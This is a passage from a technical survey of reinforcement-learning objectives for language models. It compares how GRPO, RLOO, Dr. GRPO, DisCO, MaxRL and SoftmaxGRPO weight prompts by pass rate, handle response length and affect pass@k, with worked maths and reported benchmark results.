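The integral of w(p) is F(p) = 2 arcsin √p. By the chain rule, the derivative of F is 2/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is w(p). Davis and Recht arrive at this transform, as do Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

| Pass rate p | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | GRPO weight | RLOO weight | GRPO's F(p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
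| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.33 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3 | 3.3 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | −9.95 | 10.1 | 1 | 2.94 |

Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.44 to GRPO's objective, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.59 adds only 0.18. The log-odds weights the extremes more heavily, with the same improvements adding 2.40 and 0.36. The arcsine is also bounded above by F(1) = π, so raising a pass rate from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.20.

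GRPO's weight is symmetric around p = 0.5, because the standard deviation is the same whether one counts successes or failures. It therefore gives nearly solved prompts as much extra weight as hard ones. The objective weights a percentage point of improvement five times as heavily at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5, although only one point is left to gain. It seems unlikely that any user would want this. The prompt's actual update still shrinks as p nears 1, but more slowly than under RLOO. Between 0.9 and 0.99, the effective gradient weight falls by a factor of three under GRPO and nine under RLOO.

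*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the rise near p = 1 contributes to falling pass@k after training when a dataset has many easy prompts. The rise can't be the whole explanation, since pass@k also fell under RLOO, which has a flat weight, in the same paper's experiment on grade-school mathematics.

Code for GRPO usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves the objective towards the plain average pass rate. For instance, adding 0.1 makes the weight 5.0 at p = 0.01 and 1.7 at p = 0.5, a ratio of three instead of five.

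### Where the arcsine comes from

Statisticians have used the arcsine of a square root for decades to analyse proportions. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trace it to a 1948 paper by Anscombe and call it a *variance-stabilizing transformation*.

The problem it solves is that a measured proportion is noisier in the middle of its range than at the ends. With N responses, the standard deviation of c/N is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a group of 16 this is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but 0.025 at p = 0.01. Applying a smooth function F multiplies small deviations by its slope, so the standard deviation of F(c/N) is roughly

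F′(p) √(p(1 − p)/N).

The slope F′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's weight, cancels the dependence on p and leaves 1/√N, or 0.25 for a group of 16. This approximation is poor when successes are rare. At p = 0.01, the true value for that group is about 0.19.

The same cancellation happens in the training update. Under GRPO, the mean squared advantage is p(1 − p)/p + (1 − p)p/(1 − p) = 1 for every prompt. Under RLOO, it is about p(1 − p), so a prompt with p = 0.5 adds 25 times as much noise to the batch as a prompt with p = 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation evens out the noise across prompts, but it doesn't make any one prompt's gradient more reliable, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same number.

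Whether evening out the noise helps training is an open question. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave the link between variance stabilization and stable optimization to future work, and Davis and Recht say they aren't sure why the arcsine would be a good choice.

### Two opposite complaints about difficulty

Critics of GRPO describe its "difficulty bias" in opposite directions, but both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different weights. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the pass-rate weight w(p) is too high for very easy and very hard prompts, while *DisCO* argues that the effective gradient weight is too low for those same prompts.

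*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the policy gradient of the expected reward doesn't include division by the standard deviation. This is correct, but it is a reason to drop the division only if the goal is to maximize the average pass rate. The paper's experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset and compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO kept responses shorter, especially wrong ones, while the training reward rose similarly. Since the experiment removed the divisions by standard deviation and by length together, it can't show how either one affected easy and hard prompts.

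*DisCO* instead starts from the intuition that training should learn from the one success when a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, and should still work on the remaining mistakes when it solves a problem nine times in ten. GRPO's effective gradient weight is only 0.3 in both cases, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split prompt. *DisCO* describes Dr. GRPO's factor, p(1 − p), as a partial remedy, but that factor makes the problem worse in relative terms, because dropping the division by the standard deviation widens the gap between evenly split and extreme prompts.

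To test the effect of the weight, *DisCO* compared GRPO with a version that removes the factor √(p(1 − p)). This is the same as dividing advantages by the variance, so it maximizes the log-odds. Both versions trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with eight responses each. The modified version more quickly reached a higher share of questions with every response correct and a lower share with none correct. Larger steps alone probably don't explain this, since the optimizer, AdamW, rescales steps by the size of recent gradients. Still, these shares measure training progress, and they favor pushing prompts to the extremes, as the log-odds does.

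The full DisCO method did much better than either GRPO or Dr. GRPO on the average of six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DisCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 37.6% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 53.3% |
| 7 billion | 51.3% | 59.2% | 57.5% | 62.7% |

These gains can't all be due to the weighting. DisCO also drops clipping, replaces the drift penalty with a limit on how far each update can move the model, and concentrates on the wrong responses to which the model assigns the highest probability. Putting clipping back into a simpler version of DisCO made the model's outputs lose their variety and lowered its scores, which suggests that removing clipping accounts for a substantial part of the gains.

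Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO in the same table comes closer to testing the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO scored 1.4 points lower on the small model and 1.7 points lower on the larger one. However, the two rules also differ in how they treat length and drift, and the gaps are small enough that another run might reverse them. In the arithmetic-puzzle experiment by Heckel and colleagues, RLOO and GRPO levelled off at about the same pass rate. Neither result suggests that removing the division generally improves performance.

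Removing the standard deviation may help on easy data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. They report that removing it made training more stable and effective when nearly all rewards in a group were the same, as on the easy set. They attribute this to tiny standard deviations inflating the update. However, they sampled eight responses per prompt, so the smallest nonzero standard deviation for right-or-wrong rewards is 0.33, from a 7–1 split. Dividing by it multiplies the centred rewards by about 3, compared with 2 for an even split. This modest difference may still add up over thousands of easy prompts.

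### How GRPO amplifies success

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, uses "weight" in another sense, to mean the size of the advantage on a single response. In this sense, GRPO puts more weight on reinforcing a success when p is below one half and on punishing a failure when p is above one half.

Mroueh then asks where repeated training leads. He assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, that there is no clipping, and that a drift penalty of size β ties the model to a reference model with pass rate p_ref. In each round, the trainer computes the advantages from the last version's pass rate, p_old, and then finds the best possible new model for those advantages. The new pass rate, p_new, satisfies

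ln(p_new/(1 − p_new)) = ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + w(p_old)/β.

Each round sets the log-odds of success to the reference model's log-odds plus a bonus proportional to GRPO's weight. (Mroueh adds a small constant inside the square root to keep the weight finite.) The bonus is always positive, so any pass rate at which the process settles must be above p_ref, which is Mroueh's theorem that GRPO amplifies success.

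Both RLOO and GRPO raise the pass rate. With equal weights, as in RLOO, the bonus is fixed at 1/β, so the pass rate settles after one round. GRPO's bonus changes with the pass rate. Above one half, each improvement increases the weight, which increases the next bonus. With p_ref = 0.5 and β = 2, equal weights give a pass rate of 0.62, while GRPO gives 0.73 in the first round and 0.755 in the second, then settles near 0.765. With β = 1, equal weights give 0.73, while GRPO gives 0.88, 0.96 and 0.99 in successive rounds before approaching 1.

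When the pass rate is below one half, the feedback runs the other way and can make training unstable. Mroueh finds that the process does not settle when p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5. The low pass rate produces a large bonus, which raises p to about 0.35. The weight there is much smaller, so p falls back to 0.0015 in the next round. Real training runs take small steps instead of solving each round completely, which should dampen these swings.

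His experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and β = 0.1. The average pass rate on 1,319 test questions, measured with 50 responses per question, rose from 21% to 37.5%. The pass rate quickly reached 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely changed on those the model had never solved.

This matches the theory's qualitative predictions but not its quantitative ones. At β = 0.1 the smallest possible bonus is 20, enough to raise a pass rate from 0.01 to above 0.999999, so the formula predicts near-certain success on every question the model could sometimes solve. Mroueh attributes the gap between this prediction and the results to computational and statistical errors. Unseen test questions are also harder to do well on than the training prompts the theory describes. The experiment did not include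 a run without division by the standard deviation, so it is evidence that GRPO works but not that the division helps.

### Normalizing over the whole batch

A trainer can also compute the mean and standard deviation over all responses in a batch instead of over one prompt's group, as in REINFORCE++, an algorithm Liu and colleagues describe. Its developers argue that optimizing too hard within single prompts encourages the model to exploit the reward and hurts generalization, especially when its responses are all similar.

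Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, makes a correct response's advantage exceed a wrong one's by 1/σ on every prompt. The prompts therefore have equal weight, as in RLOO, and training maximizes the average pass rate. The division changes only the step size over time. When the batch's average pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, σ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the steps grow by two thirds. An optimizer like AdamW would undo much of that growth.

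However, subtracting the batch mean, like subtracting the running average in the first table, leaves in all the noise from differences in difficulty between prompts. A trainer can avoid this by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation, which weights prompts equally and uses a low-noise baseline.

Liu and colleagues recommend this combination based on their experiments. Their recipe, Lite PPO, pairs it with a loss that counts every token equally. Lite PPO had a higher average than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. It also beat DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that counts tokens equally but divides by the group's standard deviation. The result against DAPO is only modest evidence for equal weights, because DAPO also filters prompts and treats overlong responses differently.

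### Dividing by response length

The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by the response's length, which introduces a separate distortion. This changes how much responses to the same prompt count relative to each other, so no choice of w(p) can correct it.

Suppose two wrong responses have 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. They have the same advantage, but training pushes down the probability of each token in the longer one only an eighth as hard. Among correct responses, the shorter ones get a stronger upward push per token. The model therefore learns to keep correct responses short and make wrong ones long.

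*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* connects this to the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length during training, which many people took as a sign of emerging reasoning skills. In the paper's Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed, and Dr. GRPO prevented this. GRPO also lengthened responses more than Dr. GRPO did on a small Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training. Dividing by length is the more likely cause of the extra growth, since dividing by the standard deviation affects all responses to a prompt equally.

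The bias probably doesn't explain most of the growth in response length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On 500 MATH questions, the paper found that the trained model's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965, compared with 1,039 and 621 for the model it started from. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, but the bias should have raised that ratio. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of questions in each category also changed during training.

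The distortion matters more for some models than for others. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that averaging within each response made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a reasoning model's outputs. The base model's responses to the same prompt varied much more in length, so dividing by length produced more uneven weights. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether the bias could explain its results from training on only correct or only wrong responses. The performance trends were the same with the Dr. GRPO correction.

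Dr. GRPO replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, which restores the exact policy gradient. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group counts equally. This removes the distortion within a prompt but can introduce one between prompts. If one prompt's responses average 8,000 tokens and another's average 2,000, the first prompt gets a quarter of the weight. Since hard problems tend to need longer answers, this shifts weight towards easy ones. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues found that counting tokens equally helped base models but did little for models that had already been trained further.

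### What GRPO means in current work

Training libraries have changed how they handle response length. In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that all five open-source PPO implementations it checked, including those in TRL and verl, divided by response length. In February 2026, *PrAg-PO* described the token-level loss as widely adopted and named TRL and verl among its examples.

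Papers still use the same name for several versions. *PrAg-PO* divides by the group's standard deviation and weights tokens equally. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, divides by the standard deviation and each response's length, and omits the drift penalty. On a similar task, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) uses RLOO with one clipped probability ratio per response, a drift penalty and a small bonus for varied output.

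Lambert writes that, in practice, GRPO-style training differs from RLOO mainly in where it applies the drift penalty and whether it clips. This is true of GRPO versions that don't divide by the standard deviation. Versions that do also maximize a different objective from RLOO, so someone reproducing a published GRPO result needs to know what the code divides the advantages by and how it averages over tokens.

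## Maximising the log of the pass rate

GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts and to nearly solved ones. The logarithm of the pass rate, F(p) = ln p, favors only the hard ones, because its derivative is w(p) = 1/p. Raising the pass rate by 0.09 increases this objective by 2.30 from a starting rate of 0.01, by 0.17 from 0.50, and by 0.10 from 0.90. GRPO's arcsine objective increases by 0.44, 0.18 and 0.44 for the same improvements.

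In supervised learning, a classifier is also usually trained to maximise a logarithm, the log-probability of the correct label. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* bases an update rule, MaxRL, on this parallel.

### Training only on correct responses

The gradient of ln p is ∇p/p, which equals S₁, the mean score of the correct responses. A trainer can therefore increase ln p by sampling responses, discarding the wrong ones and fine-tuning on the rest, a method called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*.

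Davis and Recht work out how closely this method's objective matches ln p. If the trainer samples N responses per prompt, averages the scores of the correct ones and skips the prompt when there are none, the objective is close to ln p and gets closer as N grows. If the trainer instead keeps sampling until it has B correct responses, the expected update is exactly the gradient of ln p. That takes B/p attempts on average, or 100 per correct response at p = 0.01, and it never finishes on a prompt the model can't solve. The same procedure could train an ordinary classifier, which would guess labels until it hit the right one and then reinforce that guess. On average, its updates would match those of standard log loss.

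The 1/p factor comes from averaging over the correct responses within each prompt. If a trainer instead pools the correct responses from all prompts and weights them equally, a prompt with eight correct responses has eight times the influence of a prompt with one. The expected update is then proportional to ∇p, so the objective is the average pass rate. Keeping only one correct response per solved prompt also gives the 1/p factor. Fine-tuning on the correct samples can therefore maximise either objective, depending on how the trainer builds the dataset.

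The link to ln p also holds only while the responses come from the current model, but trainers often collect responses once and then make many updates on them. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this approach with GRPO, starting from a model that got 42.5% of its attempts at the test problems right. One round of rejection sampling raised this to 51.2–54.4%, depending on the training prompts, and repeated rounds reached 58.5%. GRPO reached 70.1–77.1%. A control run that earned rewards only for correct formatting reached 60.3%, more than any of the rejection-sampling runs. These results suggest that filtering and fine-tuning is a weak way to maximise ln p, but they are poor evidence against ln p as an objective, since GRPO also learns from wrong responses and from fresher samples.

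### A series of pass@k terms

With a fixed number of samples, a hard prompt often yields no correct response, so the trainer can't estimate the gradient of ln p exactly. MaxRL replaces ln p with an approximation whose gradient a fixed number of samples can estimate without bias. It starts from the standard series ln(1 − x) = −(x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …). Setting x = 1 − p gives

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

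Each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent responses all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients turns the series into

∇ ln p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Maximizing ln p therefore means maximizing a weighted sum of the probabilities of at least one success in k attempts, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate, which is only the first term of this sum, so the paper calls it a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

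MaxRL keeps the first T terms. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and the coefficient 1/k cancels the k. The weights then form a geometric sum:

**w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.**

The numerator is pass@T, so the weight is pass@T divided by p. The weight is 1 for every prompt at T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows. It cannot exceed T, because it is a sum of T terms that are each at most 1.

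| Pass rate p | w, T = 16 | w, no cut | Effective gradient weight, T = 16 | Effective gradient weight, no cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 100 | 0.147 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 8.15 | 10 | 0.733 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Truncating the series matters only for hard prompts. With T = 16, raising the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.99 to the objective instead of 2.30, while the gains from the other two improvements are unchanged to two decimal places. Truncation also keeps the objective finite, with a minimum of −3.38 per prompt at T = 16. Without it, a single unsolvable prompt would make the average of ln p minus infinity, however well the model did on the other prompts.

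Without the cut, the effective gradient weight is 1 − p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this factor for MaxRL on both correct and wrong responses. It also warns that rules often differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to tell why one beats another. With T = 16, the effective gradient weight is largest at a pass rate of about 0.16. At p = 0.01 it is less than a third of its value at p = 0.5, even though the pass-rate weight is seven times as large.

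### Dividing by the number correct

REINFORCE adds up the scores of the correct responses and divides by N, the size of the group. To estimate the gradient of this objective, MaxRL divides the same sum by c, the number of correct responses, and makes no update when c is zero.

The proof that this matches the series cut at T = N takes two steps:

1. If the group contains at least one correct response, the correct ones are independent draws from all the correct responses the model could give. Their average score therefore has the expected value S₁ = ∇p/p.
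2. The group contains at least one correct response with probability pass@N. Otherwise the update is zero.

The expected update is pass@N · ∇p/p, which equals w(p) ∇p with T = N. The series is truncated because some groups contain no success.

As a result, sampling more responses changes what MaxRL maximizes. Going from 4 responses per prompt to 128 only reduces noise under RLOO, but under MaxRL it also raises the limit on a hard prompt's weight from 4 to 128 and brings the objective closer to ln p.

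Practical code subtracts the mean score of the whole group to reduce noise. The expected score is zero, so subtracting this mean from every group would leave T = N. But MaxRL's code skips groups with no correct response, which lowers T to N − 1. The mean score in such a group has expected value S₀ = −∇p/(1 − p), so subtracting it would have added ∇p/(1 − p) to the update. These groups occur with probability (1 − p)^N, so skipping them removes (1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p from the expected update, which is the last term of the series for T = N. With groups of 16, this lowers the weight at p = 0.01 from 14.9 to 14.0.

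The paper reports that skipping failed groups works better in practice. But on Heckel and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, the best rules lowered the probability of every response in such groups, so whether to skip them may depend on the task.

In code, the change from GRPO is one line. For the rewards `r` of one group:

```python
adv = (r - r.mean()) / (r.std() + 1e-6)    # GRPO
adv = (r - r.mean()) / (r.mean() + 1e-6)   # MaxRL
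```

For a group of 16, the two lines give these advantages:

| Number correct | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | MaxRL, correct | MaxRL, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 15 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.07 | −1 |

MaxRL gives a wrong response −1 whenever the group contains a success, so it penalises a rare failure less than GRPO does. With groups of two, MaxRL and RLOO are the same algorithm, because both give +1 to the correct response and −1 to the wrong one when the pair is split, and 0 to both responses otherwise.

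*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) describes the effect on single groups. Without a baseline, MaxRL's update is the full average score of the correct responses, whether the group has one success or fifteen. REINFORCE multiplies that average by c/N, the fraction of responses that are correct, so a lone success among 16 moves the model a sixteenth as far. MaxRL's updates are noisier because a full-sized step may depend on a single response that happened to be correct.

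Measurements in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggest that this noise is manageable. Subtracting the mean score reduced the variance of MaxRL's gradient at every group size from 4 to 128, with the largest reductions in small groups, although no theorem guarantees a reduction. The noise relative to the signal also fell as groups grew, as it did for RLOO and GRPO.

Dividing by the mean has another advantage when rewards are graded. GRPO's objective is then no longer a transform of the mean reward, but MaxRL with large groups still maximizes the logarithm of the mean if no reward is negative. In a version of the maze experiment below that gave higher rewards for shorter paths, MaxRL beat GRPO on both average and best-of-32 reward.

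### MaxRL against RLOO and GRPO

The paper tests MaxRL in four settings, all on-policy. The first is image classification on ImageNet, where the model guesses a label and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Maximizing ln p exactly is then the same as ordinary cross-entropy training, so the exact gradient of ln p is available for comparison.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch for 20 epochs. With 1,024 or more guesses per image, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more guesses but still did worse. REINFORCE with a baseline barely learned, and its pass rates were still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

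This confirms that MaxRL approximates its intended objective, but it is weaker evidence that ln p weights prompts better. An untrained classifier has a pass rate of about 0.001 on every image, so at first any F gives all images nearly equal weight. The gradients of p and ln p then point the same way, but the gradient of p is only about a thousandth as long. The optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, doesn't correct for this difference, and the highest learning rate the researchers tried was only ten times the one they used. REINFORCE may have stalled mostly because its steps were tiny. The paper notes that the failure may be specific to training from scratch.

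Language models start with a mix of easy and hard prompts, so the other experiments test the weighting more directly. In the second setting, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes on a 17 × 17 grid. The researchers generated a million different mazes for training and 256 more for testing. After brief supervised training, they ran 9,000 reinforcement learning steps, each with 256 mazes and between 4 and 128 responses per maze.

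MaxRL with 4 responses per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, at every k for which the researchers measured pass@k. The first result is surprising because, with 4 responses, the practical version of MaxRL has T = 3, so the hardest maze counts at most three times as much as a solved one. It's hard to see why such a mild reweighting would help more than sampling 32 times as many responses. These results come from one small model on one kind of puzzle and may not be typical.

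In the third setting, where data is scarce, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems for 50 epochs, with 128 responses per prompt. The table shows the results alongside those of a maze experiment that used less compute, with 32 mazes per step and 20,000 steps. PKPO is a rule that maximizes pass@k directly, with k = 16 in these runs.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@128 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@128 |
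| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | not listed | not listed | 27.5% | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 42.4% | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied output | 47.2% | 53.4% | 31.1% | 48.1% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.6% | 30.7% | 67.2% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.0% | 33.2% | 75.0% |

On GSM8K, MaxRL leads the other rules by about 2 to 6 points at pass@1, but it leads GRPO by 29 points at pass@128. GRPO and RLOO pushed most training prompts to a pass rate of 0 or 1, where further attempts add little, while pass rates under MaxRL stayed spread out.

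RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only at about 30. A comparison made after 10 epochs would have found MaxRL worse on pass@1.

The last setting is the closest to current practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on POLARIS-53K, which has about 50,000 mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. They compared MaxRL with GRPO on four benchmarks: AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL had a similar or better pass@1 throughout, and it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the starting model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

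The paper also measures the gain in pass@k by how many samples a user must draw before one passes the check. By this measure, MaxRL is 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. This assumes the user has a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer among many wrong ones. That is realistic for a formal proof and often for a program with good tests, but not for most mathematics questions whose answers the user doesn't already know.

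Without a verifier, a user can take the most common answer among many samples, but MaxRL's gains over GRPO are then smaller. With thousands of samples per question, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model got one more question right out of 30 than the GRPO model on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It scored 14.0% against GRPO's 7.0% on BeyondAIME, 74.0% against 72.4% on MATH-500, and 28.7% against 27.2% on Minerva.

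The researchers also sampled 4,096 responses to each AIME 2025 question. The starting model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, while the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. They take this as a sign that MaxRL can teach abilities that the starting model lacks.

The evidence for that is thin. The three questions had only 15 correct responses in 12,288 attempts, about one in 800, so modest differences in pass rate and some luck could explain part of the gap. The starting model assigned these 15 solutions much lower probability than a sample of its own wrong answers, but a model tends to assign high probability to text it generated.

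Step size also complicates the comparison. MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO in the Qwen3 runs, and the paper reports one learning rate for both rules. Zheng argues that comparing rules at a fixed learning rate can make a longer step look like a better objective, and proposes comparing them at the same update length. However, a longer step wouldn't easily explain why MaxRL was slower at first on GSM8K and better later.

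### SoftmaxGRPO and other tests

*SoftmaxGRPO*, from August 2026, arrives at almost the same weights by a different route. It gives each response in a group a share proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ is an adjustable *temperature*. The advantage is N times the response's share, minus 1. With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, the weight is

w(p) = 1/(p + δ), with δ = 1/(e^(1/τ) − 1),

so the objective is ln(p + δ). The temperature sets δ, which limits how much a hard prompt can count. At τ = 0.3, δ is 0.037 and the weight at p = 0.01 is about 21 instead of 100. At a high temperature, δ is so large that every prompt gets nearly the same weight, as in REINFORCE. As τ approaches zero, the correct responses split the whole group's weight equally between them, which gives exactly MaxRL's advantages and T = N − 1.

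Most of the paper's experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, and unlike the MaxRL experiments they included clipping and a drift penalty. With exact verifiers, the scores were:

| Task | GRPO | SoftmaxGRPO | Temperature | Responses per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 75.8% | 0.1 | 8 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 57.7% | 58.1% | 0.1 | 8 |
| DeepMath | 50.9% | 51.8% | 0.3 | 16 |

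The first two rows are close to an independent test of MaxRL, because at τ = 0.1 a lone success among eight responses gets an advantage of 6.997, compared with MaxRL's 7. The gains are all positive but small, and they are for single attempts, where MaxRL's lead was also modest. The gains were larger, at 7.0, 3.3 and 1.2 points, when the reward was a rough measure of similarity to a reference answer. An ImageNet experiment like the one in the MaxRL paper gave similar results, with SoftmaxGRPO tracking cross-entropy and REINFORCE failing to learn.

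*SoftmaxGRPO* also measured how much of the gradient came from prompts in each range of pass rates. On GSM8K, prompts with pass rates of at least 0.9 accounted for 36.4% of GRPO's gradient but only 10.0% of SoftmaxGRPO's. On Countdown, the shares were 9.6% and 5.1%. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the other GSM8K figures are erratic. SoftmaxGRPO's share was much larger than GRPO's for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.5, much smaller between 0.5 and 0.7, and much larger again between 0.7 and 0.9. A smooth change in weights would not produce this pattern on the same set of prompts, so the exact percentages probably depend a lot on which prompts fell into each range.

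On GSM8K, with eight responses per prompt, accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 75.8% for temperatures up to τ = 0.5, then fell to 61.1% at τ = 1 and 52.5% at τ = 10. These results seem to favor weighting hard prompts, but raising the temperature also shrinks the advantages. At τ = 10 they are about a tenth the size of REINFORCE's, which makes the drift penalty about ten times as strong relative to them. The lower accuracy may come from this as much as from the flatter weights.

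*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) reports a less favorable result in formal program verification. Yang trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to write and solve its own problems, with the Verus verifier checking the programs. Yang used MaxRL's advantage but saw no large or consistent difference from GRPO's in early runs, and kept MaxRL's because of its mathematical derivation. These runs were not a controlled comparison, so they can't rule out a modest benefit, but they suggest that the large gains on mazes won't appear everywhere.

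### Is likelihood the natural objective?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for maximizing the log of the pass rate on principle as well as on practical grounds. When a model can only succeed or fail, its probability of success on each input works like a likelihood, and supervised learning maximizes the logarithm of such a probability. The paper argues that reinforcement learning maximizes the plain probability only because sampling a response is not differentiable. Given a practical way around this obstacle, the paper considers maximum likelihood the "principled objective".

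Davis and Recht reject the maximum-likelihood interpretation unless a prompt has exactly one correct answer. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. If a prompt has a thousand acceptable answers, no single answer is the observed data, so the logarithm of their total probability isn't the log-likelihood of any example. Davis and Recht compare this to classification with several correct labels, where they know of no rigorous justification for the logarithm.

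The disagreement depends partly on what counts as an answer. Many mathematics problems have one correct final answer that a model can reach by many lines of reasoning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the final answer as the data and the reasoning as an unobserved variable, so p is the likelihood of the answer in the ordinary statistical sense. This works for GSM8K. For the mazes, where several paths may lead to the goal, it works only if all valid paths count as the same answer. The paper's definitions allow this, but the data is then just the fact that the model succeeded.

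In that case, the sum of logarithms is still the logarithm of the probability that the model gets every prompt right in a single pass through the dataset. Two prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average pass rate as two prompts at 0.5, but the chance of getting both right is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. A developer who cares about the number of problems solved should be indifferent between the pairs, while one who needs all of them solved should prefer the second. Calling the objective a likelihood doesn't determine which of these a developer wants.

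One usual benefit of maximum likelihood is that log loss rewards a classifier for reporting true probabilities when labels are uncertain. This doesn't favour ln p on problems with checkable answers, because the right outcome is certain and the ideal pass rate is 1 whether the objective averages ln p or p itself. The case for ln p therefore has to rest on how training proceeds before the pass rate reaches 1.

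For one small step of a given length, no weighting raises the average pass rate on the training prompts faster than w(p) = 1, because that weighting gives the gradient of the average, which is the direction of fastest increase. If MaxRL ends with a higher average, the gain must come from later steps or from better generalization to new problems. Its slow start and late lead on GSM8K fit this explanation. Hard prompts that gained little at first may have become solvable in time to contribute, while RLOO had by then pushed the pass rates of most prompts close to 0 or 1.

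Zheng reaches a similar conclusion more formally, treating ln p as one of a family of objectives whose weights are powers of p. The best choice depends on the metric, how strongly each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and the noise in the updates. A very hard prompt may have a large weight but still be a poor use of limited training steps if its pass rate hardly moves.

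## Training for success in several attempts

Reinforcement learning usually raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it can lower the chance that at least one of several hundred attempts does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models beat the models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

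Average pass@1 and average pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they are sensitive to changes on different prompts. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.05 on each of two prompts, and training raises one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.05 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.61. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of spread on Minerva, where more problems had pass rates near 1 after training, but more also had a measured pass rate of zero.

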